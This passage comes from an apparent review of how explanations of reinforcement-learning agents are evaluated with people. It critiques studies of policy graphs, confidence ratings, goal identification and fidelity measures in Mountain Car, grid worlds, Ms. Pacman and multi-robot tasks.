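People who knew the node could usually work out the action from a CAPS graph but often could not from the other graphs, so something besides the missing labels made those graphs hard to read. The three methods group states differently and produce different nodes and edges, and any of these differences could have contributed. To isolate the effect of the labels, a study would have to compare the same CAPS graph with and without them.

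The number of participants is also unclear. McCalmone and colleagues say that they recruited 120 workers, but their table contains 163 responses, and Liu and colleagues later describe the same study as having 163 workers. If 120 people gave 163 responses, some of them answered more than once, and the usual significance tests would overstate the evidence. This probably doesn't affect the main conclusion, because the p-value for comparing CAPS with the image graph on getting both answers right is about 0.00000001.

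The test may also have been easier than real use. A still picture doesn't show velocity, so workers may have matched each picture to the words for position and ignored the rest. This was easy because the three pictures were chosen for their different positions. Two nodes at the bottom of the valley, one for moving left and one for moving right, would have been much harder to tell apart.

Workers didn't have to explain why the agent acted as it did, so they could answer both questions correctly without knowing why the car drives away from the flag. The study also covered a single task, with only two features to describe.

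### Letting readers ask "what if"

Liu and colleagues ran a second study to test the step counts and failure probabilities they had added to the graphs. They sent a link to 50 students from different disciplines at Wake Forest University. About three quarters of the participants knew nothing about reinforcement learning or had only heard of it.

The students looked at a task and rated their confidence from 0 to 3. They then saw the graph and answered three questions: how many steps the agent would need, how likely it was to fail from the start, and what it would do in a particular node. After that, they could ask up to three "what if" questions by making up new situations for the agent. For each, the program showed the relevant graph and asked whether the agent's behaviour was optimal. At the end, they rated their confidence again.

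In Mountain Car, 98% of the students gave the right failure probability, 98% the right action and 80% the right number of steps. In a simple grid world, the figures were 94%, 96% and 61%. Liu and colleagues suspect that many students counted the steps on the picture of the grid instead of reading them off the graph. The question about the action named the node, so the students didn't have to identify it themselves, which most readers of the unlabelled graphs had failed to do in the first study.

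According to the abstract, 68.2% of users became more confident after receiving the counterfactual explanations. The paper's tables show smaller gains.

| Task | More confident | Less confident | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (44 students) | 21 (47.7%) | 8 (18.2%) | 15 (34.1%) |
| Grid world (51 students) | 15 (29.4%) | 10 (19.6%) | 26 (51.0%) |

A figure of 68.2% would require 30 of the 44 Mountain Car students, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. In one respect, the tables understate the method's benefit, because students who started at 3, the top of the scale, could not become more confident. Without them, 21 of 28 students gained confidence in Mountain Car and 15 of 20 in the grid world, which is 75% in both tasks. Liu and colleagues conclude that their tool is more effective in harder environments, but the difference they saw could reflect how many students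 started at 3.

Even the 75% is hard to interpret, because no group of students did the task without the tool. People may feel more confident after spending a quarter of an hour on any task. Very high and very low ratings also tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again. In Mountain Car, the six students who began with a confidence of 0 finished at 2.5 on average, while those who began at 3 finished at 2.44.

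Some evidence suggests that the added confidence was justified. In Mountain Car, 95% of the students who gained confidence had given the right number of steps, compared with 75% of those who lost confidence. In the grid world, the figures were 80% and 40%. But the groups that lost confidence were small, with eight students in one task and ten in the other.

In both CAPS studies, as with Abstract-Train-Abstract, a correct prediction may only show that the reader can look up the action in the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers identify this weakness in tests of action prediction. They also point out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so predicting the next one may reveal little about the larger plan.

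In one of several suggested alternatives, participants choose which change to a situation would make the agent act differently. Someone reading a Mountain Car graph might have to choose between moving the car to the other slope and reversing its velocity. The graph doesn't state the answer, and a reader who had mistaken the slope for the reason behind the agent's action would get it wrong.

### Several robots at once

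In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) explain teams of robots in which each robot follows its own policy and sees only what is nearby. Their summaries show which robots complete each task and which tasks have to come before others. They compared these summaries with a baseline of policy graphs, adapting CAPS to draw one graph per robot. They showed the graphs side by side and highlighted each robot's most likely sequence of tasks.

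Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists answered six questions with each kind of summary. They had to work out, for example, which robots were most likely to complete a task, or whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they answered 4.25 of the six questions correctly with the new summaries and 3.1 with the policy graphs, a significant difference.

Boggess and colleagues point out that separate graphs for each robot can mislead even a careful reader, because each robot's most likely plan need not be part of the team's most likely plan. This can happen, for example, when two robots can either rescue a victim or fight a fire.

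| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Share of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues the victim | Fights the fire | 35% |
| Fights the fire | Rescues the victim | 35% |
| Rescues the victim | Rescues the victim | 20% |
| Fights the fire | Fights the fire | 10% |

The robots rescue the victim together in only one episode in five. But each robot goes to the victim in 55% of episodes, so both graphs would highlight the rescue, and a reader would conclude that the robots usually do it together.

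The new method also produces much smaller diagrams. In the largest search-and-rescue setting, with nine robots and seven tasks, the policy graphs had 534 nodes in total and the new diagrams had eight. The comparison is uneven because each new diagram covers one episode, while the policy graphs cover all 100. Instead of the new diagrams, the participants saw a table of robots and tasks with a list of ordering rules for each of the three most common plans. The study therefore shows that a table and rules worked better than separate graphs for questions about teamwork, but it provides little evidence of how well people understand a single agent's policy graph.

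People's opinions barely reflected the difference in their scores, even though they gave their ratings after learning how many questions they had got right. They rated the new summaries as more complete, but the other six ratings, including understanding and trustworthiness, did not differ significantly. Boggess and colleagues suggest that people may have liked the policy graphs because they resemble familiar flowcharts.

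In a second study, 21 people read answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't do it and what they do next. The "why not" part comes closer than the CAPS studies to testing whether people know a reason, because participants had to apply the reason to a new case to answer correctly. They saw a map on which a robot had failed at a task, with an explanation of the conditions it had not met, and then predicted whether the robot would succeed on a different map.

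The new explanations led to significantly more correct answers than the baseline for all three kinds of question, and this time participants also rated them higher on every quality. But the test favoured them, because they distinguish conditions that must hold from those that may matter, and "maybe" was a possible answer in the "why not" test. The baseline, adapted from Hayes and Shah's method, gives only definite conditions.

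### Comprehension and trust

Qian and colleagues measured comprehension and trust separately in their study of ReShap, which is sensible because someone may understand a policy perfectly and decide on that basis not to trust it. Fifty participants received a decision tree that imitated the agent and had to work out which action the tree would choose in each of four states from the game MsPacman. The researchers recorded their accuracy and the time they took, then asked them to rate their overall trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on it at all) to 5 (would fully rely on it).

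The comprehension task barely tested whether participants understood the game. As in Qian and Zhao's earlier work, the features had no stated meaning, so participants only had to compare numbers with the thresholds in the tree. Qian and colleagues list the missing meanings as a limitation.

It is also unclear which tree the participants saw. The paper's example for the same agent has thresholds of about 20 or less, but most of the values in the questions are in the thousands. Those values fit the tree in Qian and Zhao's paper.

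The trust rating has a different problem, which is that it doesn't measure calibration. Qian and colleagues call this part of the study "trust calibration", which normally means checking whether people's trust matches how reliable a system is. That requires agents of different quality, or one agent that succeeds in some situations and fails in others. They planned to have participants compare clips of the original and simplified policies, but the study as they report it collected one overall rating of one tree. Whether an average of 4 out of 5 would be encouraging or worrying depends on how reliable the tree is.

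A test for operators could use two Mountain Car agents, one that always reaches the flag and one that gets stuck from certain starting points. For each starting point, participants would decide whether to leave the car to the agent or drive it themselves, and researchers would count how often participants chose correctly. Gyevnar and Towers recommend similar measures for people who work alongside agents, such as how well the team completes its task and how often the person and the agent get in each other's way.

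### Confidence without understanding

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) give the strongest evidence that people's sense of understanding is unreliable, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as soon as possible. One hundred people recruited online saw a game scene with an explanation of an agent's behaviour and chose which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions with each kind of explanation.

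| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

People shown the reward forecast did better than chance at identifying the agent's goal, mainly because of the agent that tried to lose a life. Only that agent had negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign, and they identified it about half the time. They did little better than chance on the other three goals. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen that matter to a network differ from those people consider important, so a person who interprets the map by human standards will consistently choose the wrong goal.

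Participants were often overconfident. More confident answers were more likely to be correct with the videos, but less likely with the descriptions of the next action. Participants also rated how easy each kind of explanation made the task and how well they understood it, but neither rating was related to their accuracy.

None of these explanations used abstract states, so the accuracy figures don't carry over to policy graphs. But ratings are probably a poor measure of understanding for policy graphs too. Participants in the robot study scored better with one summary than the other but rated the two almost equally, and SySLLM's readers preferred written summaries but didn't identify agents any more accurately with them. A study that reports only that people found a graph clear, or felt more confident after seeing it, therefore provides little evidence that they understood the agent.

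Goal identification is a good test for explanations of a whole policy because the correct answer is known and depends on long-term behaviour. Luss and colleagues used an easier version of this test in their Pacman study, with only two possible goals.

### Who takes part

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *Supplementary Materials for "ASAP"*, say it is hard to judge the practical value of explanations from existing studies. One reason they give is that studies can use crowd workers and students, who are cheap to recruit but may not be the people who need the explanations. They add that the studies differ too much in design to compare or replicate easily. They didn't test ASAP on people, and recommend that future work do so.

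The choice of participants is easier to defend for CAPS because McCalmon and colleagues wanted to help users without technical knowledge. They also expected these users to help write the predicates. The workers had not written any, but most could still use the labels, which suggests that people can read a policy graph they had no part in making.

Other stakeholders would have different knowledge and use the graph for different purposes. An operator might use the same graph every day for months and become familiar with its nodes, even if they were labeled only with numbers. A developer could look up a node's membership condition. A domain expert might do better than a layperson, or might assume that the agent behaves sensibly and overlook a fault. A study that gives people two minutes with a picture of a car can't test these possibilities. Milani and colleagues recommend taking expertise into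 account and measuring how much mental effort an explanation requires.

The agents in these studies also mostly do what they were trained to do. An auditor needs to notice when an agent does not, so a study for auditors would have to include faulty agents and record whether people found the faults.

### Measures that replace people

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers prefer measures that a computer can calculate. *XRL-Bench* (2024) adds that people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying too much on their judgement may reward persuasiveness. It recommends measuring fidelity and stability instead. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds no consensus on how to measure explainability and also warns of bias in human judgement.

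Both works call measures that don't involve people "objective". Gyevnar and Towers use the same word for measures of what people do, such as how many predictions they get right. The objection about persuasiveness is a good reason to distrust ratings, but it is much weaker against tests with correct answers, because people who believe a persuasive but false explanation should do worse on them.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose two substitutes for human judgement. The time a computer takes to choose an action stands in for the effort a person would need to work out that action, and the policy's size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it. To make the comparison fair, they rewrote every policy as a plain program that performs one simple operation after another. They made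 about 40,000 simplified policies by imitating trained agents.

The two measures can rank models differently. Decision trees score as more readable than neural networks when measured by time, because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but a small network can score better than a tree when measured by size. Kohler and colleagues see this as a strength, since the two measures represent different kinds of readability. Their results for the time measure also matched earlier user studies, which had found trees easier to understand than models built from equations. This gives the measures some support, but nobody tested people on these 40,000 policies.

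One of their examples is a Mountain Car policy that calculates a score for each action from the position $x$ and velocity $v$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left:}\quad & 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{do nothing:}\quad & -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.63\\
\text{push right:}\quad & -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
\end{aligned}$$

The car takes the action with the highest score. In state C from the earlier table, where $x = -0.5$ and $v = -0.02$, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Anyone with a calculator can check this, and the policy would score as highly readable on both measures. But a person could do the sums for every state in an episode without realising that the car is building up speed. The measures capture how easily someone can follow the calculation, which is only part of understanding the behaviour.

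They would also be poor measures for policy graphs. Deleting all the labels from a CAPS graph would make it smaller, so it would count as easier to read.

### Why fidelity is not enough

Measuring fidelity does not involve readers. In McCalmone and colleagues' tests in Mountain Car, the fidelity of CAPS was higher than or comparable to that of the other two kinds of graph. Yet the share of people who answered both questions correctly ranged from 3% to 70%.

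Fidelity can also be a poor guide to performance, as it was with Terra and colleagues' CartPole rules. In a simulated moon landing, Qian and colleagues compared two simplified versions of one agent. A decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward. A model based on logistic regression matched the agent in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of its reward, so someone who chose between the two by fidelity would have picked the one that performed much worse.

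For predicting actions, fidelity is one of three things that have to go right. The reader has to find the correct node and read the action from it, and the graph's action has to match the policy's. If we ignore lucky guesses and treat the three as independent,

$$P(\text{correct prediction}) \approx P(\text{right node}) \times P(\text{right reading}) \times \text{fidelity}.$$

In the CAPS study, 78% of readers found the right node, and 89% of those chose the right action. If the graph's fidelity were 0.95, readers working without help would predict the policy's action about 0.78 × 0.89 × 0.95 = 66% of the time. Perfect fidelity would raise this to about 69%. It would barely help readers of the numbered graph, because only 3% of them could find the right node.
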